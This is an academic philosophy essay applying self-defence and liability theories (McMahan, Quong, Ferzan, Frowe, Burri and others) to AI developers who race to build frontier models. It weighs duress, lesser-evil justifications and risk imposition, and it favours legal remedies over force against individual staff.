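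On Ferzan's view, the threatener's actual culpability triggers the right of self-defence. The defender may then rely on his own beliefs about whether force is necessary and how much is proportionate, and the person who forced him to make the judgement bears the consequences of his mistakes. McMahan objects that this gives the defender too much latitude. If a bad-tempered woman tries to pinch a man out of spite, and he wildly misreads this as an attempt on his life and kills her, the killing would count as justified. The objection matters for AI because it would be dangerous to let people who feel endangered by a company judge how much force they need. But one can reject this latitude and still make culpability the condition of liability.

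The effect of duress then depends on whether it excuses the attacker partially or completely. A partial excuse leaves her with some culpability, so she is still liable, though perhaps to less force than a fully culpable attacker would be. A complete excuse leaves her with none, so she keeps her full right not to be harmed, as a bystander does, even though she is driving at someone. A small difference in the strength of an excuse can therefore decide whether the victim does wrong by killing her in self-defence.

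If the gunman had threatened only to break the driver's arm, she would be partly excused at most, and the pedestrian could shoot her without wronging her. Suppose instead that the gunman is holding her children and will kill them unless she obeys, and that no parent could be expected to refuse. If that excuses her completely, the pedestrian acts wrongly when he shoots her, but he is excused because he fears for his life. If she shoots back, she is excused too. McMahan found this reasoning consistent in his 1994 article. It implies that each act of violence is wrong but excused, and that disinterested outsiders must not intervene. He called accepting this "a significant surrender", since most people believe that victims of innocent attackers are justified in defending themselves. Accepting it would also commit people to something close to pacifism if most soldiers on the unjust side of a war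 are innocent because they have been deceived or coerced.

Defenders of the culpability account can avoid these results by agreeing with McMahan that duress never completely excuses killing an innocent person. English law likewise does not accept duress as a defence to murder. The Model Penal Code does allow the defence, but if it acquits a driver who killed a stranger to save her own life, people can still blame her, and she may well blame herself.

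Liability on this account can also come from something the person did earlier. McMahan imagines two miners trapped by a collapsed shaft, with too little air for both to survive until rescue. One of them caused the collapse to try to kill the other, and he has a small oxygen tank. He is no longer attacking anyone, but the other miner may take the tank, even though the miner who caused the collapse will die as a result. If the collapse had been a blameless accident, taking the tank would be wrong. Likewise, if a driver had knowingly joined the gunman's gang, the pressure he later put on her would not excuse her, however great it was.

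### Acting as if the victim had no right

Jonathan Quong's moral status account doesn't require blame for liability, but it makes fewer people liable than McMahan's does. Roughly, a person becomes liable by doing something that, on the evidence available to him, could be permissible only if the people he threatens lacked a right that they actually have. The homeowner with the knife is liable because he may stab his visitor only if the visitor has lost his right not to be stabbed, and the visitor hasn't lost it. The falling man isn't liable because he isn't doing anything. A careful motorist isn't liable either, because driving carefully is compatible with everyone's rights even if the car then goes out of control. Many people share Quong's intuitions about these cases, but McMahan holds the motorist liable.

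The driver at gunpoint is liable on this account. Her act would be permissible only if the pedestrian had no right to stand in the way of her survival. She is liable even if she is distraught and knows she is wronging him, because the test concerns what would have to be true for her act to be permissible, not what she believes.

The account is hardest to accept in the homeowner's case. All his evidence indicated that the visitor was a murderer, and it isn't obvious why he should lose his right to life for drawing the conclusion any of us would have drawn. The visitor's right doesn't depend on the homeowner's evidence, but pointing this out only restates the visitor's side of the dispute. The driver at gunpoint doesn't raise this problem, because she isn't mistaken about anything.

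### If the victim has only an agent-relative permission

These accounts all look for a fact about the attacker that makes her liable, but another approach starts from the victim. Most of us think that people may give extra weight to their own lives and to the lives of those close to them. An *agent-relative permission* to kill in self-defence is based on this extra weight, so a victim can have it when a stranger who might intervene does not. The victim can have it even if the attacker has lost no rights. The driver's life matters specially to her too, so she would have the same kind of permission and could fight back. As McMahan describes the result, an innocent attacker would have only an excuse for the initial attack but a justification for resisting the counterattack.

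This fits one of our intuitions about numbers. McMahan thinks that a victim may perhaps kill ten innocent attackers to save herself, but finds it implausible that a disinterested stranger could do the same for her. We would expect this difference if the permission were agent-relative. But it is harder to believe that anyone may value their own life more than ten times as much as each attacker's.

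Thomson rejects the approach. In one of her cases, villains lock you in a dungeon without food and then put a baby in with you. You may not eat the baby, so there can be no general permission to kill to stay alive. If the permission covers only killing people who will otherwise kill you, she asks what justifies that limit, since your life matters just as much to you in the dungeon. And if it extends to killing to defend those you love, a man nobody loves might have no one permitted to defend him, while a well-loved man would have many people who could. She suspects that people mistake an excuse for a permission. We readily forgive someone who does wrong to save his own life or his child's, but that doesn't make the act permissible.

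Her question about the limit is especially hard to answer in the case of the driver, because the driver's own life was in danger before the pedestrian fired. If people had an agent-relative permission to kill bystanders to survive, the driver could claim it, and running the pedestrian over would be justified for her, not merely excused. To avoid this, a defender of the permission must explain why the pedestrian may kill the driver when she may not kill him. The obvious explanation is that she is attacking him and he wasn't attacking her, but this again appeals to a fact about the attacker. McMahan makes essentially this point when he argues that partiality cannot by itself distinguish an innocent attacker from a bystander.

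An agent-relative permission may still be useful in cases where nobody is liable. Quong thinks you may protect yourself from a falling man even though he has lost no right, because morality doesn't require you to give up your life for his. The permission explains the driver's case less well, because she can end the pedestrian's resistance by braking. If braking is fatal to her, the gunman is responsible, and her complaint is against him.

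### How the accounts compare

The verdicts below assume that the threat is deadly, that only force will stop it, and that the force is proportionate. The racer column also assumes that the racer's work unjustly threatens the public and that the racer has an excuse but no justification. Other sections examine these last two assumptions.

| Account | Villain | Coerced attacker | Mistaken homeowner | Falling person | Excused racer |
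|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (Thomson) | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Responsibility (McMahan, Otsuka) | Liable | Liable | Liable, but only barely | Not liable | Liable, because it foresees the danger |
| Culpability (Ferzan) | Liable | Liable unless the excuse is complete | Not liable if the mistake was reasonable | Not liable | Liable unless the excuse is complete |
| Moral status (Quong) | Liable | Liable | Liable | Not liable, though the victim may resist | Liable |
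| Agent-relative permission | Victim may resist; villain may not fight back | Not liable; victim may resist and attacker may fight back | Same as for the coerced attacker | Not liable; victim may resist | Not liable; the endangered public may resist |

The accounts disagree most about the homeowner and the falling person, the hardest cases for philosophers, but the argument about racers doesn't depend on those cases. It needs only the claim that people may resist someone who, under pressure, knowingly endangers an innocent person. The causal, responsibility and moral status accounts all support that claim, and so does the culpability account if the pressure does not fully excuse the person.

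### Why a racer is not like a falling man

A racing developer that says it has no choice is more like the driver at gunpoint than the man falling off the cliff. The falling man makes no decisions on the way down, but the developer decides every few months whether to train a larger model. When it says it has no choice, it means, as the driver does, that stopping would require too great a sacrifice.

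In a footnote, Thomson credits Frances Kamm with the point that if the falling man could change direction, he would be obliged to, even if it required a considerable sacrifice, greater than we would demand of a bystander. Kamm was unsure whether he would have to accept death. A racing developer can change direction whenever it likes, and nobody is asking it to accept anything like death.

The two cases also differ in foresight. On McMahan's account, the stranger with the rigged phone isn't liable because he couldn't have known what pressing the button would do. A racer, by definition, admits that its work is dangerous. This candor makes a company easier to hold responsible, but keeping quiet wouldn't protect it, because the account also covers risks that a person ought to have foreseen. Any frontier developer that has read its competitors' warnings has been told of the danger.

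The driver at gunpoint is still an imperfect comparison, because she means to hit the pedestrian, while a racer hopes to harm nobody and may think the odds are good. In that respect, a racer is more like a haulage firm that sends out lorries with doubtful brakes because its competitors do. The section on risk covers how likely the harm has to be and how much each of several companies has to contribute to it. A racer may also believe that its work makes everyone safer overall. If so, it is more like the homeowner, who thinks he has a justification, than the driver, who knows she has none. The next section deals with that belief.

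The racer's excuse is also weaker than the driver's. The driver faces being shot within seconds and has no time to think. Nobody is threatening the racer with force, and it has months to take advice, lobby for regulation or seek a deal with its rivals. Commercial pressure might reduce the racer's blame for risking other people's lives, but it is hard to see how it could remove that blame entirely. If some blame remains, the racer is liable even on Ferzan's account, which is the most favourable to the racer.

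Founders who knew that entering would speed up the race, and entered because they wanted to win it, are more like the miner who brought down the shaft than the driver who was only waiting at a red light. On the culpability account, they may be liable because of that earlier choice even if they have no acceptable alternative now. Founders who reasonably expected to make the race safer would have a good defense, but outsiders may find it hard to tell the two groups apart.

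If the public has only an agent-relative permission, racers gain less than it may seem. Such a permission normally doesn't cover strangers, but an AI catastrophe could reach almost anyone, so few people would count as strangers. The racers' own permission to fight back would matter if someone attacked their staff. But it gives them little justification for resisting a court order or the loss of a licence, because the extra weight people may give to their own lives doesn't extend to a company's market share.

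So far we have treated the racer as one person, but most people in a company don't decide whether it races. McMahan holds that liability depends on what a person does, not on membership of a group. A chief executive who chooses to race and a receptionist at the same company are therefore in very different positions, even if the company as a whole poses an unjust threat. A regulator can withdraw the company's licence without showing that either of them is liable to physical harm, but anyone who proposes to use violence has to show that the particular person who would be hurt is liable to it.

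## What if racing is justified, or the developer reasonably believes that it is?

The driver at gunpoint doesn't claim that running over the pedestrian is for the best, but some developers do claim this about racing. They argue, as Anthropic does in its case against pausing alone, that the world is safer if they take part than if they leave the field to less careful rivals.

### Why this is not a plea of duress

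A developer that pleads duress says that its rivals threaten it, so nobody could expect it to stop. A developer that argues "better us than them" says that its rivals threaten everyone and that it protects people against them. One way to tell which argument a developer is making is to ask whether it would still race if it could stop without any loss to itself. A developer that would then stop is pleading duress, while one that would carry on for the sake of public safety is claiming a lesser-evil justification, and so denies doing wrong.

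McMahan, in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, calls an act permissible if it isn't wrong all things considered, justified if there is also a positive moral reason to do it, and required if it would be wrong not to do it. Helen Frowe argues in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018) that a person who may harm someone as the lesser evil, for the sake of others, is ordinarily required to do so, because these are cases of rescue and we ordinarily have a duty to rescue. Judith Jarvis Thomson and others disagree because they think nobody can be morally required to kill an innocent person.

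If Frowe is right, a developer whose racing really is the lesser evil would do wrong by stopping. But the duty to race would apply only to racing that makes people safer, not to rushing out a product to win customers.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there are two laboratories, A and B, and B will race whatever happens. If A stops, the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent. If A races, the chance is either 4 or 7 per cent, depending on whether A's safety research lowers the risk more than its competition with B raises it. I invented these figures, and they are not estimates of the real danger.

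If the true figure is 7 per cent, racing has no lesser-evil justification, because it adds two percentage points to the danger. If it is 4 per cent, racing removes one point. In a country of 50 million people, where the catastrophe would kill everyone, one point amounts to 500,000 expected deaths, which is too many to dismiss.

But a lower total is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lesser-evil justification requires a "substantial disparity" between the harm a person does and the good she achieves. The people she harms still have their right not to be harmed, and a small net gain doesn't override it. So we need to know how much of the 4 per cent comes from A's own systems. Call that part *c*. The rest, 4 − *c*, comes from B. Since B alone would have posed a danger of 5 per cent, A prevents 5 − (4 − *c*), or 1 + *c*. (Chances don't add up quite so neatly,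 but with small numbers the error is slight.)

| Danger from A's own systems | Danger left from B | Danger A prevents | Prevented for each unit caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1 point | 4 points | 1.3 |
| 1 point | 3 points | 2 points | 2 |
| 0.25 points | 3.75 points | 1.25 points | 5 |
| 0.05 points | 3.95 points | 1.05 points | 21 |

The total is 4 per cent in every row, but the moral positions are very different. Most people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Lab A in the top row is more like a bystander who turns a trolley away from four people and onto three, and far fewer of us would approve of that. A's position may be even worse, because the bystander only redirects an existing danger, while A creates a new one. McMahan suspects this difference matters less than a large difference in numbers, but the numbers don't strongly favour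 A until its own systems are very safe.

A defender of Lab A has a good reply. The people whom A endangers are also the people it protects, whereas the workman on the side track dies to save five others. If everyone's own risk falls from 5 to 4 per cent, nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient to reduce the patient's risk of death from 5 to 4 per cent doesn't need a ratio of five to one, even though the operation itself might kill him. McMahan mentions a principle of Derek Parfit's that supports this reply. Roughly, an act is wrong if the people affected would lack good enough reason to agree to it, and people do have reason to consent to a lower risk.

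I think this is the strongest argument a racer has, but it falls short in two ways. First, Parfit's principle identifies some acts as wrong but doesn't imply that every other act is right. Second, the surgeon may operate without asking only because the patient can't answer. If the patient were awake, operating without asking would wrong him, however good the figures. The endangered public can answer, and they have not agreed. Because the numbers are favourable, Lab A has an excellent reason to ask for the public's consent, but a much weaker reason to go ahead without it.

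A must also compare racing with everything else it could do, not only with stopping. McMahan says that harming the innocent is the lesser evil only if there is no other way to avert a substantially greater harm. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two runaway trolleys are each heading for five people, and a bystander has time to divert only one. She can send the first down a track where it will kill a workman, or the second down an empty track. She may not divert the first, because she can save just as many people without killing anybody. Likewise, if A could help bring about a rule that bound both laboratories and cut the danger to 1 per cent, the comparison between 4 and 5 would no longer justify racing. A might answer that it can race and campaign for the rule at the same time, and as things stand it may be right. Its justification would then last only until the rule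 took effect.

### When each rival thinks it is the safer one

Lab B may reason exactly as Lab A does. Each then believes that it is safer than the other. At least one of them is mistaken, and both are if they are equally careless.

The laboratories may instead mean that each lowers the danger by taking part, given that the other is racing. Both can be right. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if either laboratory races alone and 4 per cent if both do, perhaps because each exposes the other's mistakes. Then either laboratory would increase the danger by stopping alone. But developers usually argue that their rivals are careless, not that having two competitors is safer. If the danger depends mainly on how careful the winner is, A's presence helps only if A is the safer of the two, in which case B's presence hurts, so the usual argument can't justify both laboratories in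 racing.

An outsider who knew only that both laboratories made the claim could not give either one better than even odds of being right. If Lab A's risk is equally likely to be 4 or 7 per cent, it averages 5.5 per cent, which is worse than the 5 per cent that would follow if A stopped. A would have to be two-thirds sure of the favourable figure to break even, and surer than that to show a substantial gain. Outsiders often know more than this. One laboratory may have better safeguards, and independent evaluators may be able to confirm it. But a laboratory's confidence in itself is poor evidence when its rival is equally confident.

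### The bombers and the villagers

Suppose that a threatener really is justified. Does that oblige the people she endangers to let her go ahead?

McMahan's main case concerns a crew of five airmen in a just war. Bombing a certain target is the only way to save 100 innocent civilians, but the explosion will throw debris onto a tiny village in a neutral country and kill its five inhabitants. McMahan stipulates that the bombing is justified and that everybody knows the facts. The villagers have an anti-aircraft gun. May they shoot the plane down?

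Most people with whom McMahan has discussed the case think the villagers may shoot at the bombers. He once defended that view but now rejects it, though he doesn't claim to have a decisive argument. If the bombers were liable to defensive harm, the villagers could shoot at them and the bombers would have no right to shoot back, even though the bombers are risking their lives for strangers and the villagers are acting for themselves. Neutral strangers could also attack the bombers, and so, it seems, could the enemy soldiers whose own crimes made the bombing necessary. McMahan finds these results very hard to believe, and he concludes that people who act with justification are not liable to defensive harm.

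McMahan also rejects the argument that the villagers may kill the bombers because people may give their own lives extra weight. Suppose you can escape a murderer only by crossing a narrow, wobbly bridge on which an innocent woman is sitting. Few people think you may shake the bridge until she falls off. McMahan argues that if extra concern for their own lives justified the villagers in killing five people who aren't liable, the same kind of concern would justify you in killing the woman.

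Still, if the villagers have a remote control that can jam the plane's bomb doors, McMahan thinks that they may use it, although the 100 civilians will then die, because preventing people from being saved is less serious than killing them. He compares this to a man who shoots a would-be murderer in self-defence, knowing that the murderer is a brilliant surgeon who was going to save two lives the next day. The shooting seems permissible, but throwing a grenade that also killed two bystanders would not. If the bombing would save enough people, however, even jamming the doors would be wrong.

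In *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, Steinhoff (2016) argues that the villagers may shoot the plane down. He thinks McMahan overlooks the most obvious difference between the two groups, that the bombers threaten the villagers' rights while the villagers were infringing nobody's rights by living in their village. McMahan agrees that the villagers keep their right to life, and Steinhoff asks how they can have lost the right to defend it when they have done nothing to forfeit either. In his view, the bombers may still shoot back because their mission is so important, though not by a right of self-defence. Steinhoff also denies that a person's liability is enough to justify killing him, so it doesn't follow from the bombers' liability that any passing stranger may shoot the plane down.

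I think Steinhoff has the better argument about the right of self-defence, because it is odd to have a right to life that one may not protect. McMahan's worry about enemy soldiers is still awkward for anyone who thinks the bombers are simply liable. But one of McMahan's own examples favours the villagers. In 1939 the Soviet Union went to war with Finland to seize territory it wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The later siege, in which more than a million civilians died, showed that its fears were well founded. Yet even if the Soviets had a lesser-evil justification, few people would conclude that the Finns should have put down their guns.

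The same disagreement arises in Defensive Trolley, a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An engineer is about to turn a trolley away from five people and towards a workman. The workman can stop her only by throwing a grenade, which will destroy the switch and kill her, and the trolley will then hit the five.

| Philosopher | Is the justified engineer liable? | What may the workman do? |
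|---|---|---|
| Steinhoff, Rodin, Hosein, Draper | Yes. She threatens someone who has a right not to suffer the harm, and her justification doesn't change that | Those who hold this view typically let him kill her, even though the five will die |
| Quong | No. She doesn't treat him as if he had no rights | Kill her, at least if this doesn't prevent the rescue of the five |
| McMahan | No. Justice gives no reason to shift the harm to her | Jam the switch harmlessly, but not kill her |
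| Frowe | No | Neither. He may not kill her even after the five are safe |

Frowe argues that if morality requires the engineer to turn the trolley, it can't also permit the workman to stop the engineer. Steinhoff reports in *Why We Shouldn’t Reject Conflicts* (2014) that Victor Tadros is similarly strict, holding that innocent bystanders must not counterattack a bomber who is justifiably attacking an ammunition factory.

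People can be owed compensation for a harm that they may not forcibly resist. When the state knocks down a house to build a road, it owes the owner compensation, but the owner may not fight off the bulldozers. So although those who think the engineer is liable often point out that the workman's family could claim compensation, this is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What the public may do to a justified racer

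If Lab A really does reduce everyone's danger from 5 to 4 per cent, the public hardly need to settle this dispute. The villagers save their lives by stopping the bombers, but the public would make themselves less safe by stopping Lab A alone, so stopping it wouldn't be a defence.

The dispute matters when racing helps most people and endangers others. Suppose that A's work lowers the risk for the world overall but raises it for the inhabitants of one small country, where A has built its largest data centre. The inhabitants are then in the villagers' position. On McMahan's view, their government could refuse A electricity or a permit, which is like jamming the bomb doors, but nobody could defend the country by killing A's engineers. On Frowe's view, the government could not even refuse A these things if A had a duty to race. Steinhoff's view would leave the inhabitants freest to resist, though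 any force would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

Suppose a regulator can stop both laboratories. Only the danger from B justified A in racing, so once B has to stop, A can't justify continuing by pointing to what B would have done. Similarly, in McMahan's story, if the enemy soldiers had already decided to spare the 100 civilians, the bombers would have no reason left to drop a bomb that would kill the villagers. The "better us than them" argument therefore counts against stopping one developer while others carry on, but not against a rule that effectively binds them all. Racers will reply that no government can bind every rival, and in particular that democratic governments can't bind authoritarian ones. If that is true, it limits what a national rule can achieve, and the favourable figures, if anyone could establish them, would count against a rule that stopped only the safest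 company.

McMahan recognises an exception that could matter to founders. A justified act may still make a person liable if her own earlier wrongdoing created the conditions that justify it. If Lab A recklessly started the race with Lab B but now reduces the danger by staying in, A might be right to continue and yet be liable to bear the burden of making the situation safe.

### The racer who is reasonably mistaken

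The more likely difficulty is that nobody knows whether the figure is 4 or 7 per cent. Suppose it is 7, but Lab A has studied the question honestly and all its evidence points to 4. Its racing is unjustified on the facts, though justified on its evidence.

On the responsibility account, A is liable for the same reason as the homeowner who mistakes an innocent visitor for a murderer, because it has chosen to endanger people on a false belief. Critics have found this unfair when a person's evidence indicates that she is required to use force, not merely permitted to. If the homeowner had reason to think that the visitor was about to murder her child, we would expect her to defend the child, and it seems harsh to treat her as a gambler who lost her bet. Lab A could draw on Frowe to make the same objection. If racing were the lesser evil, it would be A's duty, so a developer that reasonably believes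 this isn't gambling either. But the homeowner didn't choose to have a visitor. The developer's decision looks much more like a gamble, because it chose to go into this business, usually profits from it, and has months or years in which to have someone else check its figures.

Quong's moral status account implies the opposite verdict on A. On this account, the homeowner is liable because he treats the visitor as if he lacked a right that he has. Lang (2022) explains in *Defensive Liability and the Moral Status Account* that such an attacker can be entirely blameless. A person who wrongly believes she is choosing the lesser evil doesn't make this mistake, because she accepts that her victim has a right but thinks something more important outweighs it. Quong's account therefore implies that a racer that falsely believes it is making the world safer isn't liable, however many people it endangers.

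David Clark counts this against Quong's account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and I think he is right. Suppose a bystander sees five shop-window dummies on the main track, reasonably takes them for people, and turns the trolley towards the workman. Like the homeowner, she is about to kill an innocent man because of an understandable error. It is hard to see why his claim against her should be weaker than the visitor's against the homeowner just because she respects his right to life and is wrong only about how many people are in danger. Clark adds that mistakenly believing you are endangering no one also seems able to make you liable, which the moral status account doesn't allow for either.

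On the culpability account, A's liability depends on whether it is to blame for its mistake. Christie, in *Mortal Mistakes*, argues that Quong had no good ground for dismissing culpability, and the example of the racer gives this criticism some support. Suppose one company commissions independent tests, publishes the results and would stop if they were bad, while another adopted the "better us than them" argument because its investors liked it. Both may hold the same false belief, and Quong's account excuses neither and makes neither liable. On the culpability account, the first company isn't liable if its mistake was reasonable, but the second is liable because it is to blame for not finding out, even though this account usually favors racers.

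Even if the careful company isn't liable, the public might still have an agent-relative permission to resist, or be able to stop A by a legal order that physically harms nobody. But they would have to show that the order would make them safer, which again depends on the figures.

### Does a developer do harm or only enable it?

Some racers might instead claim a justification that doesn't depend on making the world safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a pair of cases from Draper about whether pressure can justify helping someone else do harm. In Gun 1, a villain will kill you unless you shoot an innocent person. In Gun 2, the villain's gun is locked in a safe, and he will kill you unless you give him the code. If you do, he will shoot the innocent person himself.

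Many people feel that you may give up the code in Gun 2 but may not fire in Gun 1, or at least that firing is much harder to justify. (The encyclopedia entry reverses these verdicts, but this must be a slip, since the argument that follows works only in this order.) The usual explanation is that doing harm is harder to justify than enabling others to do it. If justification also excludes liability, a person who gives up the code under threat isn't liable, though she would be if she pulled the trigger herself. Her duress would then help justify her act, not just excuse it. Philosophers dispute both the distinction and its weight. The distinction also protects only people who have a justification, so someone who gave the villain the code for money might be as liable as the villain.

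A developer can contribute to a catastrophe by enabling others to do harm or by doing harm itself. If terrorists use its model to design a weapon, the developer has enabled their attack. If its progress frightens a rival into cutting corners, it has at most contributed to harm that the rival does. But if the developer's own AI system escapes its control and does the damage, there is no other person between the company and the victims. Even if the system is itself an agent, I think the company has done more than enable the harm, because it designed the system, trained it and set it running. Similarly, someone who breeds a savage dog and lets it loose in a park does more than enable the biting. Racers who warn about losing control of AI are warning mainly about this kind of harm, for which Gun 1 is the closer comparison.

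Even where a developer only enables harm, Gun 2 does little to justify racing. In that case, you give up the code because the villain will otherwise kill you, and one innocent person dies in your place. A developer that races stands to lose customers, investors or its lead, and it may be endangering millions. Hardly anyone thinks you would be justified in giving a murderer the code to keep your job. A developer that releases a model it expects terrorists to use, because a rival would otherwise take its market, has no better justification.

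## Does imposing a risk, as one contributor among many, make a developer liable?

The driver at gunpoint will kill the pedestrian unless somebody stops her, and she alone is driving. A frontier developer's next training run, by contrast, may harm nobody, and if it does end in disaster, thousands of people will have contributed, from the executives who ordered the run to the engineers who made the chips. Either difference could defeat the claim that a developer who races is liable to defensive force.

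Some philosophers hold that a mere chance of harm never makes anyone liable. Montague, in *Defending Defensive Targeted Killings*, an essay on drone strikes against terrorists, argues that a person may kill in defence of an innocent victim only if the victim's death would otherwise be inevitable, not just "highly probable". If the attack was going to fail anyway, the killing was impermissible, and the probabilities affect only how much the killer is to blame. McMahan describes two motorists who expose each other to the same small risk by driving, until one car goes out of control and heads for the other. Most people think that only the driver of the runaway car is liable. McMahan concludes that people become liable by being responsible for an actual threat, and that taking a risk is not enough.

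Read strictly, this makes a racing developer liable today only if its work will in fact cause a catastrophe unless someone intervenes, and nobody knows whether it will. But careful motorists are the usual test case for how far responsibility for a risk extends, so it makes sense to start with them.

### The careful motorist and the rigged phone

In McMahan's case, a man keeps his car in good repair and always drives cautiously, but a freak mishap sends the car towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up with him inside. McMahan thinks the driver is liable, although he is blameless, because he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing there was a tiny risk he would lose control. The pedestrian could also have prevented the accident by staying at home, but she was not exposing anyone to a comparable danger. McMahan concedes that this difference has only slight moral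 significance. It decides the case only because the harm can't be shared. If it could be, he thinks the pedestrian might have to accept an injury herself rather than kill the driver.

The driver's reasons for being on the road don't change this much. If we exempt an ambulance driver, McMahan can find no principled place to draw the line before we also exempt a father taking his child to the doctor, a man taking his dog to the vet and a philosopher on the way to a colloquium. A good purpose protects a driver from liability only if it is important enough to justify the harm that will actually occur. On this account, racing to cure diseases doesn't make a developer any less liable unless the cures would justify the catastrophe.

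McMahan exempts the stranger whose phone has been rigged so that his call would set off a bomb, because phone calls don't normally endanger people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the stranger seems to differ only in degree from a careful driver. A rigged phone is very unlikely but not impossible, and a careful driver is also very unlikely to kill anyone. It would be strange if a small difference between two tiny probabilities decided which man a victim may kill without wronging him.

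In *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, Burri (2020) argues that foreseeability does not distinguish the two men. If "foreseeable" harm means harm that would come as no surprise, neither man could foresee it, and if it means harm that is merely conceivable, both could. A numerical threshold between these extremes doesn't work either, because people seldom know how much risk they impose and there is often no single correct figure. The risk from an experienced owner walking a gentle dog, for example, depends on whether one compares her with all such walkers in one year or over ten.

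Burri counts an activity as foreseeably risky if it comes with duties of care, meaning that it is permissible only for people who take certain precautions. Driving qualifies because drivers must learn to drive, slow down in bad weather and stay sober, whereas making a phone call requires no similar precautions. On this view, people who engage in a foreseeably risky activity are responsible only for the dangers that the precautions are there to prevent. If a carefully driven car startles a heart patient on his porch and he dies, the driver is not responsible, because the duties of driving have nothing to do with startling people.

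By this test, frontier development is a risky activity. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, guard them against theft and publish policies on when they would hold back, partly to prevent a loss of control. They could hardly say afterwards that a loss of control was as unforeseeable as a bomb in a telephone. Another advantage of the test is that we don't have to calculate the risk first, since there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency.

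### Is taking a risk too slight a ground for losing a right to life?

Seth Lazar thinks McMahan puts far too much weight on the motorist's choice. His objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that doing something slightly risky and then having bizarre bad luck is not significant enough to overcome the constraint on killing. Pedestrians also know that cars go out of control, so a person who walks beside a road has some responsibility for being there. If the motorist and the pedestrian both helped bring about a situation in which one must die, it isn't clear why they shouldn't toss a coin.

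Burri develops a similar doubt. Those who hold the motorist liable say that he gambled and lost, and that it is fair to make gamblers bear their losses. She asks us to imagine a society where everybody has the same opportunities and drives about equally often. Tonight's pedestrian was driving yesterday and would have made the same choice as the driver, so they differ only in their luck. Or suppose the driver has a disability that makes walking painful, while the pedestrian loves walking and has no use for a car. Then the driver has been pushed into a gamble that the pedestrian never had to consider, and it seems unfair that the driver should die for taking it.

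Burri concludes that the appeal to fairness works only if five conditions hold. People must have equal opportunities, the gamble must be reasonably avoidable, everyone must know that risk-takers will have to bear the harm, independent moral reasons must support that rule, and the risks must not be reciprocal.

Racers meet two of these conditions less well than motorists do. The public don't train frontier models, so they don't expose developers to anything like the risk that developers impose on them. And people who can found or run a frontier company usually have other good ways to make a living, unlike the disabled driver. But no existing society offers equal opportunities, and no settled rule requires developers to compensate for whatever harm they cause. After a large enough catastrophe, no company could compensate the victims. That is a good independent reason to prefer preventing the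 harm to charging developers for it afterwards, but it doesn't show that developers agreed to a rule requiring compensation.

Burri thinks culpability is the more secure ground for liability because her conditions rarely hold. People who culpably endanger others could reasonably have avoided doing so and had reason to know they should, no matter how unjust their society is. On this view, a careless developer would be liable, but one that took every reasonable precaution would not be liable merely because its work was risky.

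### Is frontier development like careful driving?

Quong argues on different grounds that the careful motorist isn't liable. Nearly everyone benefits from careful driving, including people without cars, who depend on buses and deliveries. The risk of any one journey is very low, and it doesn't fall mainly on one group. Quong infers that the practice is justified and that nobody has a right that others refrain from it. On his account, the pedestrian may still defend herself.

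Helen Frowe denies that the benefits of one journey can justify the risks of another. The benefit of lorries keeping the shops stocked doesn't justify a trip to the cinema, which has to be worth its own small risk. She also argues that Quong conflates two rights. A pedestrian may have no right that people stay off the roads, but she can still have a right that they not run her over. On Frowe's view, a driver may take the risk if he is willing to bear the harm when things go wrong, so he may not fight off a pedestrian who is trying to save herself.

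If Quong is right, though, a developer might argue that AI is also a generally beneficial practice. Many people already use it at work or to learn, and everyone could gain if it speeds up medical research. Some development does resemble careful driving. A company that trains a small model to read X-rays imposes little risk and benefits patients.

The comparison with driving is much less favourable to a racer. Motorists must obey laws that a legislature made, pass a test that somebody else set and usually carry insurance. Most of the people they endanger also use the roads. Frontier developers largely write their own safety standards, and the people who would suffer if those standards failed have not agreed to them and cannot avoid the risk. A car out of control may kill several people, but the catastrophes that racers warn about could kill millions. Developers could fairly reply that cars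 also came before traffic laws, but that supports making laws for AI quickly and hardly justifies racing as though they already existed.

Quong's defence also covers only careful driving, so reckless drivers cannot appeal to the benefits of driving carefully. Fear of falling behind leads a racer to continue work it admits is dangerous. The racer is more like a motorist who speeds through fog because another car is close behind him than one who keeps to the limit. Amodei himself calls building AI too fast reckless.

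If Frowe is right, the developer's position is worse still. The next training run has to be worth its own risk, however useful today's models are. Most of the next model's benefits would still be available if the developer trained it later and more safely, so the developer must weigh the danger against the value of having those benefits sooner. That value may be large, since people will die of diseases that an earlier cure would have stopped. But it is smaller than the total value of AI, which developers often cite.

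### Acting when nobody knows the facts

A careful drive that ends in a death was permissible on the evidence but not in light of all the facts. Burri adopts Derek Parfit's account, on which an act is permissible on the evidence when it would be permissible if the things that the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe were true.

The distinction applies to people who resist as well as to people who take risks. Suppose that someone injures an engineer to stop a training run that would have ended harmlessly. The engineer threatened nobody, so on the facts she was not liable, and her attacker wronged her. He may have had good evidence for his fears, but on Montague's view this affects only whether he is to blame. If the run would have caused a catastrophe, injuring her might have been justified, but he would have had the same evidence and could not have known beforehand which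 case he was in.

McMahan considers a way round this difficulty, and it doesn't help here. He thinks a villain who pulls the trigger of a gun that the villain wrongly believes is loaded may well be liable, despite threatening nobody, because the villain is culpably trying to kill. But once liability no longer requires a real threat, McMahan sees no principled way to avoid extending it to people who merely intend to kill somebody, or who are simply nasty. In any case, racers aren't trying to cause a catastrophe. If their work turns out to be harmless, they have neither caused harm nor attempted it.

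Experts disagree deeply about the evidence. Some researchers think the danger of an AI catastrophe is practically nil, while others put it at one in ten or more. If the sceptics are right, racers pose no catastrophic threat, the public have nothing to defend themselves against, and restrictions on frontier work would delay its benefits for no good reason. But a reasonable person can be worried without refuting the sceptics. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance that the danger is zero and an even chance that it is one in ten. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 5 per cent. If a careful trip to the cinema has one chance in 100,000 of killing somebody, the catastrophe is 5,000 times as likely, and far worse. A person would have to be 99.99 per cent sure that the sceptics are right for the two probabilities to be equal.

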